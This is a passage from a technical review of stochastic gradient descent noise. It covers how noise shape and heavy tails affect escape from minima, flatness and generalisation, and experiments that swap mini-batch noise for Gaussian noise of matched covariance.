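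It is less clear that SGD has to satisfy these conditions. Ma and Ying say that it can't converge to a minimum without linear stability, but in the linear approximation a typical run returns to the minimum whenever the average of log|1 − S| is negative. Here, that allows the unusual example to have an a² of more than 300,000. The one-parameter regression model without target errors also converges at η = 0.8, although its variance grows without limit. In a real network, rare excursions could still matter, because a large one may carry the parameters to where the linear approximation no longer holds. The theorem describes minima that are stable of order k but doesn't prove that SGD finds only these.

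### From small gradients to smooth predictions

Small example gradients matter for new data because of how a network uses its input. The first layer multiplies the input vector z by a weight matrix W. Let g be the gradient of the output with respect to Wz. The gradient with respect to W is then gzᵀ, and the gradient with respect to the input is Wᵀg, so

|input gradient| ≤ (‖W‖/|z|) · |weight gradient|,

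where ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. If ‖W‖ is 2, the input has length 10 and the weight gradient has length 3, the input gradient is at most 0.6. A small change in the input then changes the prediction only slightly.

Ma and Ying turn this into a bound on the error for new data. Suppose that all but a fraction ε of new inputs lie within a distance δ of a training example, and that the outputs and targets are at most M in size. If the minimum is stable of order k and the network is smooth enough near it, the expected squared error is at most of order

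n^(1/k) δ² + εM².

For 50,000 examples, the factor n^(1/k) is 224 at k = 2, 15 at k = 4 and 3.9 at k = 8, so stability of higher orders gives a much better bound. But δ must be small, which is plausible only if the data lie close to a low-dimensional surface.

Ma and Ying tested the link between weight gradients and input gradients in a fully connected network on FashionMNIST and a convolutional network on CIFAR-10. Solutions with smaller weight gradients also had smaller input gradients, and both were smaller with larger learning rates and smaller batches. These results support the link between flatness and smooth predictions. They don't cover the higher moments, because Ma and Ying measured both gradients as root mean squares, which correspond to k = 1.

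### Do heavy tails improve generalisation?

Gürbüzbalaban and colleagues cite Martin and Mahoney, who in 2019 fitted power laws to the eigenvalues of networks' weight matrices and found that heavier tails were associated with better generalisation. Hodgkinson and Mahoney point out that such eigenvalues can come from strong correlations between weights as well as from heavy-tailed weights. They also note that several changes that make tails heavier, including smaller batches and larger steps, often improve performance. But these changes also affect the noise covariance and the sharpness of the solution, so the heavier tails may not be what improves performance.

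One proposed explanation is compressibility. If a million independent weights follow a power law with index 1.5, the largest 1% typically account for about 97% of the sum of squares, compared with 8.5% for Gaussian weights. One could therefore set most of the heavy-tailed weights to zero with little change to the weight vector. A network with fewer effective parameters has less capacity to overfit.

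The argument depends on heavy tails across the weights of one network, but the Kesten condition gives heavy tails for one weight across many runs, which can occur without the former. In the regression model of Gürbüzbalaban and colleagues, all directions are equivalent, so the deviation from the minimum has a heavy-tailed length but a uniformly random direction. With many parameters, the coordinates of that deviation in any single run look Gaussian. The largest 1% of coordinates by magnitude contribute about 8.5% of the deviation's squared length, whatever the tail index.

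Another explanation uses fractal dimension, which measures how densely a path fills space. In two or more dimensions, a Brownian path has dimension 2 and the path of an α-stable process has dimension α. Şimşekli and colleagues argued in 2020 that heavier tails reduce the effective dimension of training and so improve generalisation. Generalisation bounds of this type grow roughly as the square root of the dimension, so reducing the dimension from 2 to 1.5 lowers them by only about 13%.

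Reducing this dimension requires jumps in the driving noise, not just heavy-tailed parameters. The Gaussian SDE for regression has power-law tails, but over short times its path resembles Brownian motion and still has dimension 2. The argument applies only to a continuous-time model, because SGD itself takes discrete steps and visits a countable set of points, which has dimension zero for every kind of noise.

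Another approach uses algorithmic stability, which measures how much the loss on a new example changes when one training example is replaced. If this change is small, performance on the training data is a good guide to performance on new data. Raj and colleagues studied the stability of heavy-tailed SGD in 2023. The choice of loss matters because, if the parameters have a tail index of 1.5, the expected squared error of a linear model is infinite and can't be usefully bounded. The average of |error|^p can still be finite for p below 1.5, but a bound on it doesn't rule out rare runs with very large squared errors.

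Regression is also a clear case where heavier tails hurt. In the one-parameter model with Gaussian inputs, the variance settles at ησ²/(2 − 3η), and the expected loss on new data exceeds its minimum by half of this. The excess is 0.03σ² at η = 0.1, 0.5σ² at η = 0.5 and 1.5σ² at η = 0.6, and it becomes infinite at η = 2/3. Over the same range, the tail index falls from about 17 to 2. The model has only one minimum, so large excursions can't lead to a better solution. In a network with many minima, they could move the parameters from a worse minimum to a better one.

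## How the tails of the noise decide which minima SGD leaves

SGD usually has to cross a barrier of higher loss to move from one minimum to another. The full gradient pulls the parameters back down, so SGD crosses only when an unusual series of mini-batches pushes them up. The chance of such a series depends on the tails of the noise, and two noise distributions with the same covariance can give escape times that differ by orders of magnitude.

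### The Gaussian escape time

In 1940 the physicist Hendrik Kramers calculated how long a particle takes to cross an energy barrier under thermal noise. His formula also applies to the Gaussian SDE. Take one parameter, a barrier of height ΔL, and single-example noise with variance σ² everywhere. The average escape time is about

(2π/√(h|h_s|)) · exp(2BΔL/(ησ²)),

where h is the curvature at the minimum and h_s the negative curvature at the top of the barrier. The exponential matters most. With ΔL = 0.5, σ = 1 and η/B = 0.05 it is e²⁰, or about 485 million. Doubling the learning rate reduces it to e¹⁰, about 22,000.

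Curvature has little effect in this formula because it appears only in the factor in front of the exponential. It has a larger effect when the noise is stronger in sharper directions, as it often is near a minimum. *A Diffusion Theory For Deep Learning Dynamics* (Xie et al., 2020) analyses this case. If the noise variance equals the curvature h, the exponent becomes 2BΔL/(ηh), so SGD leaves the sharper of two equally deep minima exponentially sooner.

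For a quadratic valley whose edge lies at distance b from the minimum, ΔL is ½hb² and the exponent simplifies to Bb²/η. The curvature has cancelled, and only the width of the valley remains. *Noise and Fluctuation of Finite Learning Rate Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2020) points out that multiplying the loss by a constant therefore doesn't change the continuous-time prediction, whereas in discrete time it makes escape from a sharp minimum faster. The earlier formula for SGD's variance explains the difference. With finite steps the exponent is

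(Bb²/η)(1 − ηh/2),

which is a quarter smaller than the SDE's at ηh = 0.5.

This finite-step correction subtracts Bb²h/2 from the exponent, a fixed amount that becomes negligible compared with Bb²/η as η shrinks. *Exponential escape efficiency of SGD from sharp minima in non-stationary regime* (2021) proves more generally that, with Gaussian noise, discrete and continuous SGD have the same escape exponent in the limit of small η. Any error in the exponent that remains in this limit must therefore come from the shape of the noise.

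### Why a small learning rate doesn't fix the exponent

The theorem by Li, Tai and E does not rule out such an error, because it only limits the error in average outcomes to a constant times η² over a fixed training time. The probability of escape within that time is far smaller than η². At η = 0.05 and B = 1, for example, η² is 0.0025, while e⁻²⁰, the scale of the escape probability, is about two in a billion. A model's estimate of the escape probability could be wrong by a factor of a thousand and still satisfy the theorem.

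Training for longer doesn't help either. Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues (2024) note in *What is the long-run distribution of stochastic gradient descent?* that the SDE needs a time exponential in 1/η to settle into its long-run distribution, which is far longer than the fixed time the guarantee covers.

The central limit theorem has the same weakness. SGD climbs a slope only when its gradients, averaged over roughly 1/η steps, have the wrong sign. The theorem describes the typical fluctuations of this average, which shrink as the number of steps grows, but climbing requires a deviation that does not shrink.

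The probability that the average of n Poisson counts, each with mean 1, reaches 2 is e^(−0.386n) to leading order. A Gaussian with the same mean and variance gives e^(−0.5n), which is too low by a factor of about 10 at n = 20 and about 87,000 at n = 100. The relative error at 2 grows as more counts are averaged, even though the centre of the distribution becomes more Gaussian.

### The exponent for light-tailed noise

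The correct exponent depends on all the cumulants at once, through the cumulant generating function. Call the negative of a single example's gradient noise its push, since SGD steps against the gradient. Then

K(q) = log E exp(q · push),

and the m-th cumulant of the push, divided by m!, is the coefficient of q^m in K.

A short calculation shows how K enters. Assume that SGD has settled and that the probability of finding it near x is proportional to exp(−(B/η)V(x)). Let q be the slope V′(x). A single example with gradient g moves the parameter by −ηg/B, so SGD came from a point that is exp(−qg) times as probable as x. The distribution stays the same after a step only if the average of exp(−qg) is 1. Since g equals L′(x) minus the push, this condition reads

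K(q) = qL′(x).

Solving it at every point between the minimum and the barrier gives q, and the escape time is about

exp((B/η) ∫ q dx).

For Gaussian noise, K(q) = σ²q²/2. Then q = 2L′/σ², and the integral is 2ΔL/σ², as in Kramers' formula.

Azizian and colleagues develop the general theory for many parameters, directly for the discrete steps of SGD. They assign every path through parameter space an action, which is zero along the gradient flow and rises with the improbability of the noise needed to follow the path. The smallest action of any path over a barrier determines the exponent, and with one parameter it is the integral above. Their theorems require noise with tails no heavier than a Gaussian's. For quadratic losses, *Large deviations rates for stochastic gradient descent with strongly convex functions* (2022) proves exact exponential rates for any noise with a finite cumulant generating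 function, which Poisson noise has. *Large Deviations Analysis For Regret Minimizing Stochastic Approximation Algorithms* (2024) derives escape times for noise that need not be additive, Gaussian or bounded.

### A barrier under Poisson noise

Take the loss ½x² with a barrier at x = 1, where the valley ends. Let the push be a Poisson count with mean 1, minus 1, so that it has variance 1 and its rare large values point towards the barrier. The condition becomes

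e^q − 1 − q = qx.

At the barrier this gives q ≈ 1.26, compared with 2 for Gaussian noise. The integral from 0 to 1 is 0.719, compared with 1. The table shows the resulting exponential factors.

| η/B | Gaussian noise | Poisson noise, skewed outwards | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 22,000 | 1,330 | 17 |
| 0.05 | 4.9 × 10⁸ | 1.8 × 10⁶ | 274 |
| 0.025 | 2.4 × 10¹⁷ | 3.1 × 10¹² | 75,000 |

At η/B = 0.05, SGD escapes about 270 times faster than the Gaussian model predicts. The model's exponent is too large by 39% at every batch size, so doubling the batch size squares the factor by which the model overestimates the escape time. A larger batch reduces the skewness of each step, but it also puts the barrier further out in the tail, from 6.3 standard deviations from the minimum at η/B = 0.05 to 8.9 at η/B = 0.025.

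Reversing the skewness makes the push 1 minus the count. The push still has variance 1, but it can never exceed 1. An update therefore moves the parameter from x to at most (1 − η)x + η, which is below 1 whenever x is. SGD never crosses the barrier, for any learning rate up to 1 and any batch size, but the Gaussian model still predicts a factor of e²⁰ at η/B = 0.05. In the formula, q grows without limit as x approaches 1, and the integral diverges.

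Real datasets impose similar limits. In the earlier example with targets 0, 0, 0, 0 and 5, the loss has its minimum at 1, and every step of ordinary SGD moves the parameter towards an average of some of the targets. A parameter that starts at the minimum can therefore never fall below 0.

### How steep the barrier has to be

The Poisson example exaggerates what one should expect in a large network, because the slope at its barrier is as large as the standard deviation of a single example's gradient. In a quadratic valley, skewness changes the exponent by a fraction of about

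−(4/9) · (skewness of the push) · (slope at the barrier)/σ,

as long as this fraction is small. Moving the barrier to x = 0.1 and reducing η/B to 0.0005 leaves the Gaussian factor at e²⁰, but the slope now never exceeds 0.1σ. With the same outward-skewed Poisson noise, SGD escapes only 2.3 times faster than the Gaussian model predicts.

Mori, Ziyin and colleagues (2021), in *Power-law escape rate of SGD*, observe that the variance of the gradient noise is usually much larger than the squared full gradient. If this also holds along the direction of escape, moderate skewness has little effect on the exponent. Rare, very large gradients could still change the exponent, because they raise K(q) steeply even at small q.

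### Which valley SGD settles in

Escape times also determine where SGD spends its time in the long run. With two valleys, SGD divides its time between them in proportion to their escape times, to leading order. For more than two, Azizian and colleagues calculate an energy for each valley from how unlikely SGD is to make each of the transitions that lead to it. The probability of finding SGD near a minimum then falls exponentially with energy divided by η. Gaussian noise of constant variance gives energies of 2L/σ², so SGD is most likely to be near the lowest minimum. With other noise, the most likely minimum need not be the one with the lowest loss.

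Skewness alone can create such a preference. Two copies of the valley ½x², placed side by side so that each has its edge at distance 0.5 from its minimum, have the same depth, width and curvature. Under Poisson noise skewed to the right, the effective barrier is 0.207 for leaving the left valley and 0.334 for leaving the right one, compared with 0.25 for both under Gaussian noise. At η/B = 0.02, SGD spends about 550 times as long in the right valley as in the left, whereas under the Gaussian model it would spend equal time in each.

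The same theory predicts how long SGD takes to find the lowest minimum. *The global convergence time of stochastic gradient descent in non-convex landscapes* (Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues, 2025) proves that this time grows like e^(E/η), where E depends on the minimum that takes longest to escape among those SGD is likely to meet on the way. The paper also simulates a loss with three valleys in a row, starting SGD in the middle one. Some runs went directly to the lowest valley, on one side. Others first fell into the valley on the other side and took so long to escape that they dominated the average time. Over 500 runs at each learning rate η, the logarithm of the average time rose in proportion to 1/η, with a slope close to the predicted one. The simulation used Gaussian noise, so it supports the exponential law but doesn't test how the shape of the noise changes E.

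### Escape by a single jump

For noise with a power-law tail, K(q) is infinite for every q that favours the heavy tail, and the exponential law no longer holds. Suppose the noise in one step exceeds t in the outward direction with probability t^(−α) for large t. A step moves the parameter by η times the noise, so it covers a distance w or more with probability (η/w)^α. The wait for such a step is about

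(w/η)^α steps.

With α = 1.5 and η = 0.01, the wait to leave the minimum is 1,000 steps if the edge is at distance 1 and 2,800 if it is at distance 2. The height of the barrier doesn't affect the wait, because the parameter jumps to the other side without passing through the points in between. Halving η multiplies the wait by 2.8, whereas with light-tailed noise it squares the exponential factor in the wait.

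Increasing the batch size also delays escape less. If the gradients of single examples have this tail, escape usually comes from one example in the batch, whose gradient must be B times as large to make up for the averaging. The number of steps to escape grows as B^(α−1), so for α = 1.5 a batch of 100 takes ten times as many steps as a batch of one.

Imkeller and Pavlyukevich proved this law in 2006 for Lévy-driven SDEs with one parameter, and Şimşekli and colleagues applied it to SGD. On the time scale of the escapes, the process looks like a random walk between minima. If two valleys meet at a barrier, the ratio of the times spent in them equals the ratio of the distances from their minima to the barrier, raised to the power α. For example, if the distances are 1 and 2 and α = 1.5, the process spends 74% of its time in the wider valley, regardless of which valley is deeper.

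If the tail index α differs between parameters, as Battash and Lindenbaum assume, SGD most likely escapes along a parameter with heavier-tailed noise. At η = 0.01, a parameter with α = 1.5 crosses a distance of 1 about four times as often as one with α = 1.8.

The continuous model describes SGD's escape times only if the steps are small. *First Exit Time Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Descent Under Heavy-Tailed Gradient Noise* (2019) compares simulated exit times with those at a very small learning rate, averaged over 100 runs. The error grew with the learning rate η. It behaved similarly in an experiment where the only noise came from mini-batches of 10, and larger networks needed smaller steps.

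Noise that grows with distance produces different power laws. In the regression model of the previous section, the tail index of the parameter is about 1.8/η for small η, so the chance of a large excursion still falls exponentially in 1/η.

### Width and curvature

Şimşekli and colleagues proposed that the single-jump law explains SGD's preference for wide minima. Width here means the distance from the minimum to the edge of its basin, the region from which gradient flow leads back to the minimum. Curvature describes the loss only close to the minimum, so a basin can be sharp at the bottom and still very wide.

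The table compares three quadratic valleys at η/B = 0.05. The heavy-tailed noise has index 1.5 and the same strength in all three.

| Curvature | Distance to edge | Barrier height | Exponent, Gaussian with variance 1 | Exponent, Gaussian with variance equal to curvature | Escape time, heavy-tailed, relative to top row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 20 | 20 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 20 | 5 | 0.35 |
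| 4 | 1 | 2 | 80 | 20 | 1 |

Under heavy-tailed noise, SGD escapes the valley in the middle row soonest because that valley is narrow. It takes equally long to escape the other two, although one is four times as sharp. Sharpness corresponds to narrowness only if the barriers have similar heights. In these valleys, escape times under Gaussian noise aligned with the curvature also depend on width, so a preference for wide minima does not prove that the noise is heavy-tailed. If the heavy-tailed noise were stronger in sharper valleys, curvature would also affect escape times through the strength of the noise.

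Width has the same drawback as sharpness when used to predict performance on new data, because rescaling the weights of a ReLU network also moves the edges of its basins. The escape laws describe which minima SGD leaves, but only experiments can show whether the remaining minima generalise better.

### Clipped jumps and narrow basins

Limiting the length of each update makes the preference for wide basins much stronger. *Global Dynamics of Heavy-Tailed SGDs in Nonconvex Loss Landscape* (Wang and Rhee, 2025) studies SGD with power-law noise and updates no longer than a fixed threshold b, extending a one-parameter result by Wang, Oh and Rhee.

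Let J be the smallest number of jumps of length b or less that can carry the parameters out of a basin. With one parameter, J is the distance to the nearest edge divided by b, rounded up. With several parameters, J can be smaller because gradient flow between jumps can help the parameters escape.

For an escape, all J jumps must happen before the gradient pulls the parameters back, which takes about 1/η steps. A step produces a large jump with a probability of order η^α. Each further jump must then come within the next 1/η steps, which has a probability of order η^(α−1). Multiplying these probabilities gives an escape time of order

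1/η^(1 + J(α−1)).

For α = 1.5 and η = 0.01, this is 1,000 steps for J = 1, 10,000 for J = 2 and 100,000 for J = 3, leaving out constants that depend on the basin. At η = 0.0001, each additional jump multiplies the number of steps by 100 instead of 10.

Wang and Rhee prove that the fraction of time clipped SGD spends near the minima with the largest J approaches 1 as η goes to zero. Without clipping, J is 1 everywhere, and every basin keeps a fixed share of the time. The theorem assumes a tail index above 1, noise in every direction, and a landscape in which the easiest escapes connect all the basins. If they connect only some basins, the preference for the largest J applies within each connected group.

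Since J is a whole number, basins of slightly different width can have the same J. With b = 0.5, basins whose nearest edges are 0.55 and 0.95 from their minima both have J = 2, so clipping excludes neither.

Wang and Rhee simulated SGD on a one-parameter loss with four minima, which lie 0.21, 0.64, 0.21 and 0.62 from the nearest edges of their basins. With a clipping threshold of b = 0.5, the minimum number of jumps needed to escape, J, is 2 for the two wide basins and 1 for the two narrow ones. They started SGD in a narrow basin and ran it ten times for ten million steps each, with η = 0.001. With Gaussian noise, SGD stayed in narrow basins for extremely long times. With heavy-tailed noise (α = 1.2), it visited all four basins, and when the same noise was clipped, it spent almost all its time in the wide ones.

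This result depends on keeping the limit b on the length of the update fixed as η shrinks. The usual gradient clipping limits the gradient to a fixed c, and so limits the update to ηc. As η falls, SGD then needs more and more jumps to leave a basin, and the escape time becomes exponential in 1/η again. Clipping the gradient at a fixed c also shifts the average step, as described earlier, but with a fixed b that shift disappears as η goes to zero.

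### Tests with injected noise

Wang and Rhee also turned the theorem into a training method. At each step they take the difference between a small-batch and a large-batch gradient, multiply it by a random number from a power law with index 1.4, add the result to a small-batch gradient, and clip the update. One version uses the same small batch for the difference and for the gradient it is added to, and the other draws a separate small batch for each.

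The method was tested on image classifiers, with five runs per setting. The table shows test accuracy and the average change in training loss after a small random perturbation of the weights. This change is smaller at flatter solutions.

| Method | SVHN accuracy | SVHN loss change | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 loss change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small-batch SGD | 85.9% | 0.041 | 74.5% | 0.039 |
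| Clipping only | 86.0% | 0.037 | 74.2% | 0.055 |
| Injected noise only | 30.5% | 2.45 | 40.1% | 3.71 |
| Both, separate batches | 88.3% | 0.002 | 76.2% | 0.023 |
| Both, same batch | 88.2% | 0.003 | 75.5% | 0.060 |

Heavy-tailed noise without clipping ruined training, even with a smaller learning rate and many more steps. Clipping alone made little difference, because ordinary updates rarely reached the threshold. Combining heavy-tailed noise with clipping gave higher accuracy on both datasets, though on CIFAR-10 the confidence intervals overlap with those of small-batch SGD. The same-batch version also found minima on CIFAR-10 that were no flatter than those of small-batch SGD, so flatness can't be the whole explanation.

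The experiments show that the method can help, but they don't isolate the tails as the cause. The injection also makes the noise stronger overall, and no run used light-tailed noise of equal strength. In addition, the method ended with 5,000 steps of large-batch SGD without injected noise, a phase the small-batch baseline lacked. Less noise at the end of training often improves accuracy by itself.

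A second set of experiments added a clipped heavy-tailed step after every step of Adam. In six combinations of network and dataset, test accuracy was 1.1 to 2.9 percentage points higher than with Adam alone. The extra step used fresh gradients and a learning rate of 0.1, so the method amounted to mixing Adam with SGD. An extra step with ordinary mini-batch noise would have been a useful comparison.

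### Escape with a finite dataset

These experiments inject noise with power-law tails, which ordinary mini-batch noise may not have. The noise from a finite dataset is bounded, so it can behave like heavy-tailed noise only over a limited range of learning rates.

In the earlier example of 50,000 gradients that follow a power law with index 1.5, the largest is typically about 1,400 times the size of an ordinary one. If an ordinary gradient has size 1, one example can move the parameters by at most about 1,400·η/B, so crossing a distance of 1 in a single jump requires η/B above roughly 0.0007. At η = 0.01 and B = 128, the longest jump from one example is about 0.11, so SGD would need about ten such jumps in quick succession to cross that distance.

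As η/B shrinks further, the number of jumps keeps growing, and the theory of Azizian and colleagues for light-tailed noise applies. The exponential and power-law escape times can therefore both be right for the same dataset, at different learning rates. Estimates of the tail index for real networks are too unreliable to show which one applies in practice. Comparing the size of the largest single-example gradients with the width of the basin would be more informative.

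### Noise that vanishes at the minimum

Most of these calculations hold the strength of the noise constant within a basin. Mori and colleagues derive a different approximation for the squared loss, in which the covariance of a single example's gradient is 2L(x)H, where H is the Hessian at the minimum. The noise then weakens as the loss falls. In the Gaussian SDE with this covariance, the escape time is proportional to

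(L_s/L_\*)^(B/(ηh) + 1 − n/2),

where L_s and L_\* are the losses at the top of the barrier and at the minimum, h is the curvature at the minimum along the escape path, and n is the number of directions with substantial curvature.

The escape time now depends on the ratio of the losses instead of their difference. With h = 1, n = 2 and η/B = 0.05, the exponent is 20, so a barrier with twice the loss of the minimum multiplies the escape time by about a million. Every two additional curved directions lower the exponent by one, and the minimum is unstable with more than 42 in total. The power law that Mori and colleagues describe is in the loss ratio, and the escape time remains exponential in B/η. Gaussian noise whose strength varies with position is enough to produce this power law.

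As L_\* approaches zero, the escape time grows to infinity. Heavy-tailed noise can't move SGD out of a zero-loss minimum, because the mini-batch noise there is zero. SGD can still leave after a small disturbance if its steps amplify deviations, as described by the linear stability conditions in the previous section.

Azizian et al. and Wang and Rhee both exclude this case by assuming noise in every direction at every point. That assumption also fails whenever a network has more parameters than training examples, because the mini-batch gradients then can't span the parameter space.

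### Whether training crosses barriers at all

Wang and Rhee argue that exponential escape times are too long to explain how SGD finds flat minima within a normal training run, so they consider heavy tails. But SGD may reach flat minima without leaving any basin, because it can drift along a connected valley of solutions and can't stay where the curvature makes its steps unstable. Neither mechanism requires non-Gaussian noise or crossing a barrier.

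Şimşekli and colleagues themselves cite observations that SGD crosses no barriers, except perhaps very early in training. They couldn't tell whether the sudden drop in accuracy in their own experiment was a jump to another basin or a move to a better part of the same one. Azizian and colleagues note that some neural networks provably have no local minima with higher loss than the global minimum, and for these networks the time to reach the lowest loss does not grow exponentially in 1/η.

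Even where barriers exist, the shape of light-tailed noise affects the outcome for only some of them. If we ignore the factor in front of the exponential, a run of 100,000 steps is likely to cross a barrier only if the exponent is below about 11.5. In the Poisson example with outward skewness, the true exponent is 72% of the Gaussian one, so the two models give different predictions for barriers with a Gaussian exponent between about 11.5 and 16. Under either noise, SGD would probably cross barriers below this range and fail to cross those above it.

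## Experiments that replace mini-batch noise with Gaussian noise

Researchers can test whether the shape of the noise matters in a real network by training it twice, once with ordinary mini-batch noise and once with Gaussian noise of the same covariance. In image classifiers at ordinary batch sizes, this change has hardly affected test accuracy, so most of the benefit of SGD's noise on these benchmarks seems to come from its covariance. There is far less evidence for very small batches and for language models, where the higher moments should matter more.

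### Gaussian noise with the right covariance

The direct way to generate such noise is to compute the covariance matrix and multiply a vector of standard Gaussian numbers by its square root. With a million parameters the matrix has 10¹² entries, and it changes at every step. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *On the Noisy Gradient Descent that Generalizes as SGD*, avoid the matrix by putting random weights on the training examples. A mini-batch gradient is a weighted sum of all n single-example gradients, in which the B examples in the batch have weight 1/B and the others have weight zero. For Gaussian noise, Wu and colleagues instead give example i the weight

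1/n + (ε_i − ε̄)/√(nB),

where the ε_i are independent standard Gaussian numbers and ε̄ is their average. The noise is then a sum of Gaussian terms, so it is exactly Gaussian, and its covariance is exactly Σ/B. In the toy dataset with gradients 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6 and a batch size of one, the noise is (−ε₁ − ε₂ − ε₃ − ε₄ + 4ε₅)/√5. Its variance is (4 + 16)/5 = 4, the same as that of the mini-batch noise.

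With 50,000 examples and B = 100, the random part of each weight has a standard deviation about 22 times 1/n, so almost half of the weights are negative, and the step pushes up the loss on those examples. Each step also needs a pass through the whole dataset, which is 500 times the work of a mini-batch step and limits the method to small datasets.

### Image classifiers trained with Gaussian noise

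Wu and colleagues compared the two kinds of noise in three settings.

| Network | Training data | Batch size matched |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network with 11,330 parameters | 1,000 FashionMNIST images | 50 |
| VGG-11 without normalisation | 25,000 SVHN images | 100 |
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 without data augmentation | 100 |

In all three, test accuracy with Gaussian noise ended at about the same level as with SGD. The Gaussian runs reached that level sooner, so the two procedures are not fully equivalent, but the experiments don't establish why.

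They also tried noise that was further from Gaussian. At each step they drew a batch of B′ examples, multiplied each example's gradient by an independent Gaussian number, and rescaled the result to keep the covariance. This noise is symmetric, and near a minimum its excess kurtosis in a single parameter is about 3(K − 1)/B′, where K is the kurtosis of single-example gradients without subtracting 3. The excess kurtosis of ordinary mini-batch noise is (K − 3)/B. In the FashionMNIST experiment, B was 50 and B′ was as low as 10. At B′ = 10, the replacement noise had more than 15 times the excess kurtosis of the original if K is above 3. Test accuracy was again about the same.

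A third variant, which includes each example in the batch independently with probability B/n, also matched SGD. This is weaker evidence because the third and fourth cumulants of the variant's noise are close to those of ordinary mini-batch noise.

Li, Malladi and Arora point out a flaw in the ResNet-18 comparison. The network used batch normalisation, which rescales signals using their average and spread over the batch. An example's gradient therefore depends on which other examples are in the batch, so the covariances of the two kinds of noise don't match exactly. They repeated the test on CIFAR-10 with group normalisation, which treats each image separately, and without momentum or data augmentation. With a batch size of 125 and an initial learning rate of 0.8, SGD reached a test accuracy of 89.4% and noisy gradient descent 89.3%. Full-batch gradient descent at the same learning rate reached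 only 75.5%. Further runs gave similar results.

| Network | Batch size | Learning rate | Full-batch gradient descent | SGD | Noisy gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreResNet32 | 125 | 0.8 | 76.5% | 86.9% | 86.8% |
| VGG16 | 125 | 0.8 | 80.9% | 86.8% | 86.5% |
| PreResNet32 | 500 | 3.2 | not run | 82.3% | 82.5% |

Noise clearly affects accuracy on CIFAR-10, so the close match between SGD and noisy gradient descent isn't just a result of every method scoring the same on that benchmark. The comparison can't detect very small effects, though. Each set of curves took about a week to compute on one graphics card, and the accuracies are reported without error ranges. The runs at a batch size of 125 are more informative than the one at 500, because an image classifier's gradient noise is closer to Gaussian at the larger batch size.

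Matched noise can also restore accuracy lost to large batches. Wu and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. Test accuracy was 76.4% with a batch size of 500 and 59.2% with 5,000. Adding noise from randomly weighted examples to the batches of 5,000 raised it to 76.5%. They tuned the strength of the noise for the best result instead of calculating it, so the experiment shows that such noise is enough to recover the lost accuracy but doesn't test the theory's prediction of how much is needed.

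### Adding differences between mini-batches

*Stochastic Gradient and Langevin Processes* (Cheng, Yin and colleagues, 2019) uses a method that takes less computation to change the higher moments while controlling the covariance. It adds to each SGD step a multiple of the difference between two other mini-batch gradients. This difference has mean zero and a covariance proportional to Σ. It has no skewness, because swapping the two batches only changes its sign.

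The experiments used a small convolutional network and VGG19, trained on CIFAR-10 for 2,000 epochs with constant learning rates and no batch normalisation or dropout. The ordinary SGD runs used learning rates (η) from 0.001 to 0.128 and batch sizes (B) from 32 to 512. Test accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of η/B. At a fixed η/B, changing η and B together made no clear difference to accuracy.

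Cheng and colleagues then added noise to runs with a low η/B. One experiment raised the noise covariance to that of SGD with eight times the learning rate. The other kept the learning rate the same and raised the noise covariance of batches of 256 or 512 to that of a batch of 128. In both experiments, accuracy rose to about that of ordinary SGD with the same covariance.

The added noise isn't Gaussian, but by the cumulant rules the test still removes most of the higher moments. When the covariance matches that of SGD with a learning rate eight times larger, the third cumulant accumulates at 1/64 of the rate in the matching SGD run, and the fourth at about 5%. The next table compares this test with the others, including SVAG, which moves SGD towards its Gaussian SDE as its parameter l grows.

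| Test, at equal covariance | Third cumulant remaining | Fourth cumulant remaining | Learning rate relative to SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian replacement | 0% | 0% | same |
| Added differences, matching an eightfold learning rate | 1.6% | 5.0% | 1/8 |
| Added differences, batch of 512 matching 128 | 6.3% | 30% | same |
| SVAG with l = 32 | 4.6% | 1.7% | 1/32 |

Cheng and colleagues also prove that, in the limit of small steps, the noise affects the long-run distribution only through its covariance, provided the covariance per unit of time stays fixed. The theorem requires bounded noise, and its guarantee is weak at practical step sizes. Halving the distance to the limit can take 256 times as many steps, compared with four times as many for Gaussian noise.

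### Training results with SVAG

Li, Malladi and Arora trained PreResNet32 and VGG16 on CIFAR-10 with SVAG, using a batch size of 128, an initial learning rate of 0.8 and values of l up to 32. They used batch normalisation, group normalisation and, for VGG16, no normalisation. As l rose, test accuracy stayed close to that of SGD throughout training. This also held for cyclic and cosine learning-rate schedules, and on SVHN with a batch size of 128. Since a larger l removes both the higher moments and the finite-step error, neither seems essential to accuracy in these settings.

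One of the two kinds of exception occurred on CIFAR-10 with a batch size of 1,024 and a learning rate of 6.4, where SVAG settled on a different curve from SGD. Gradient measurements had predicted this failure, because the squared full gradient was no longer small compared with the noise variance. Noise from such a large batch is also nearly Gaussian in image classifiers, so the finite step size is a more likely cause than non-Gaussian noise.

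On CIFAR-100, networks with group normalisation became more accurate as l grew, even at a batch size of 128. SGD did worse there than its Gaussian SDE. Either SGD's finite step size or the shape of its noise could explain this.

These results seem to conflict with the experiment by Smith and colleagues described earlier, in which taking several small steps on each batch lowered test accuracy although the Gaussian SDE stayed the same. But N small steps on one batch follow that batch's own loss closely, which adds about

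(η²/4)(1 − 1/N) · ∇(tr Σ/B)

to the average movement, a push towards regions with more noise. SVAG and the added batch differences leave the average gradient unchanged. The accuracy lost in the experiment by Smith and colleagues may therefore come from this push and not from smaller steps in general.

### Full-batch training with a gradient penalty

In *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) removed the sampling noise altogether. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with the gradient of all 50,000 images at every step and changed the procedure until it generalised as well as SGD.

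| Training method | Steps | Accuracy on held-out images |
|---|---|---|
| SGD, batch size 128 | 117,000 | 95.70% |
| Full batch, settings from SGD | 300 | 75.42% |
| Full batch, longer training and slower warm-up | 3,000 | 87.36% |
| The same with clipping | 3,000 | 93.85% |
| The same with clipping, gradient penalty and double learning rate | 3,000 | 95.68% |

The penalty is η/4 times the mean squared gradient over fixed blocks of 32 images. It has the form that Smith and colleagues derived for mini-batch SGD. Doubling the learning rate without the penalty slightly lowered accuracy, so the penalty was necessary for the final gain. Adding a penalty of this kind to SGD had no significant effect, which is expected if SGD is already implicitly regularised in a similar way.

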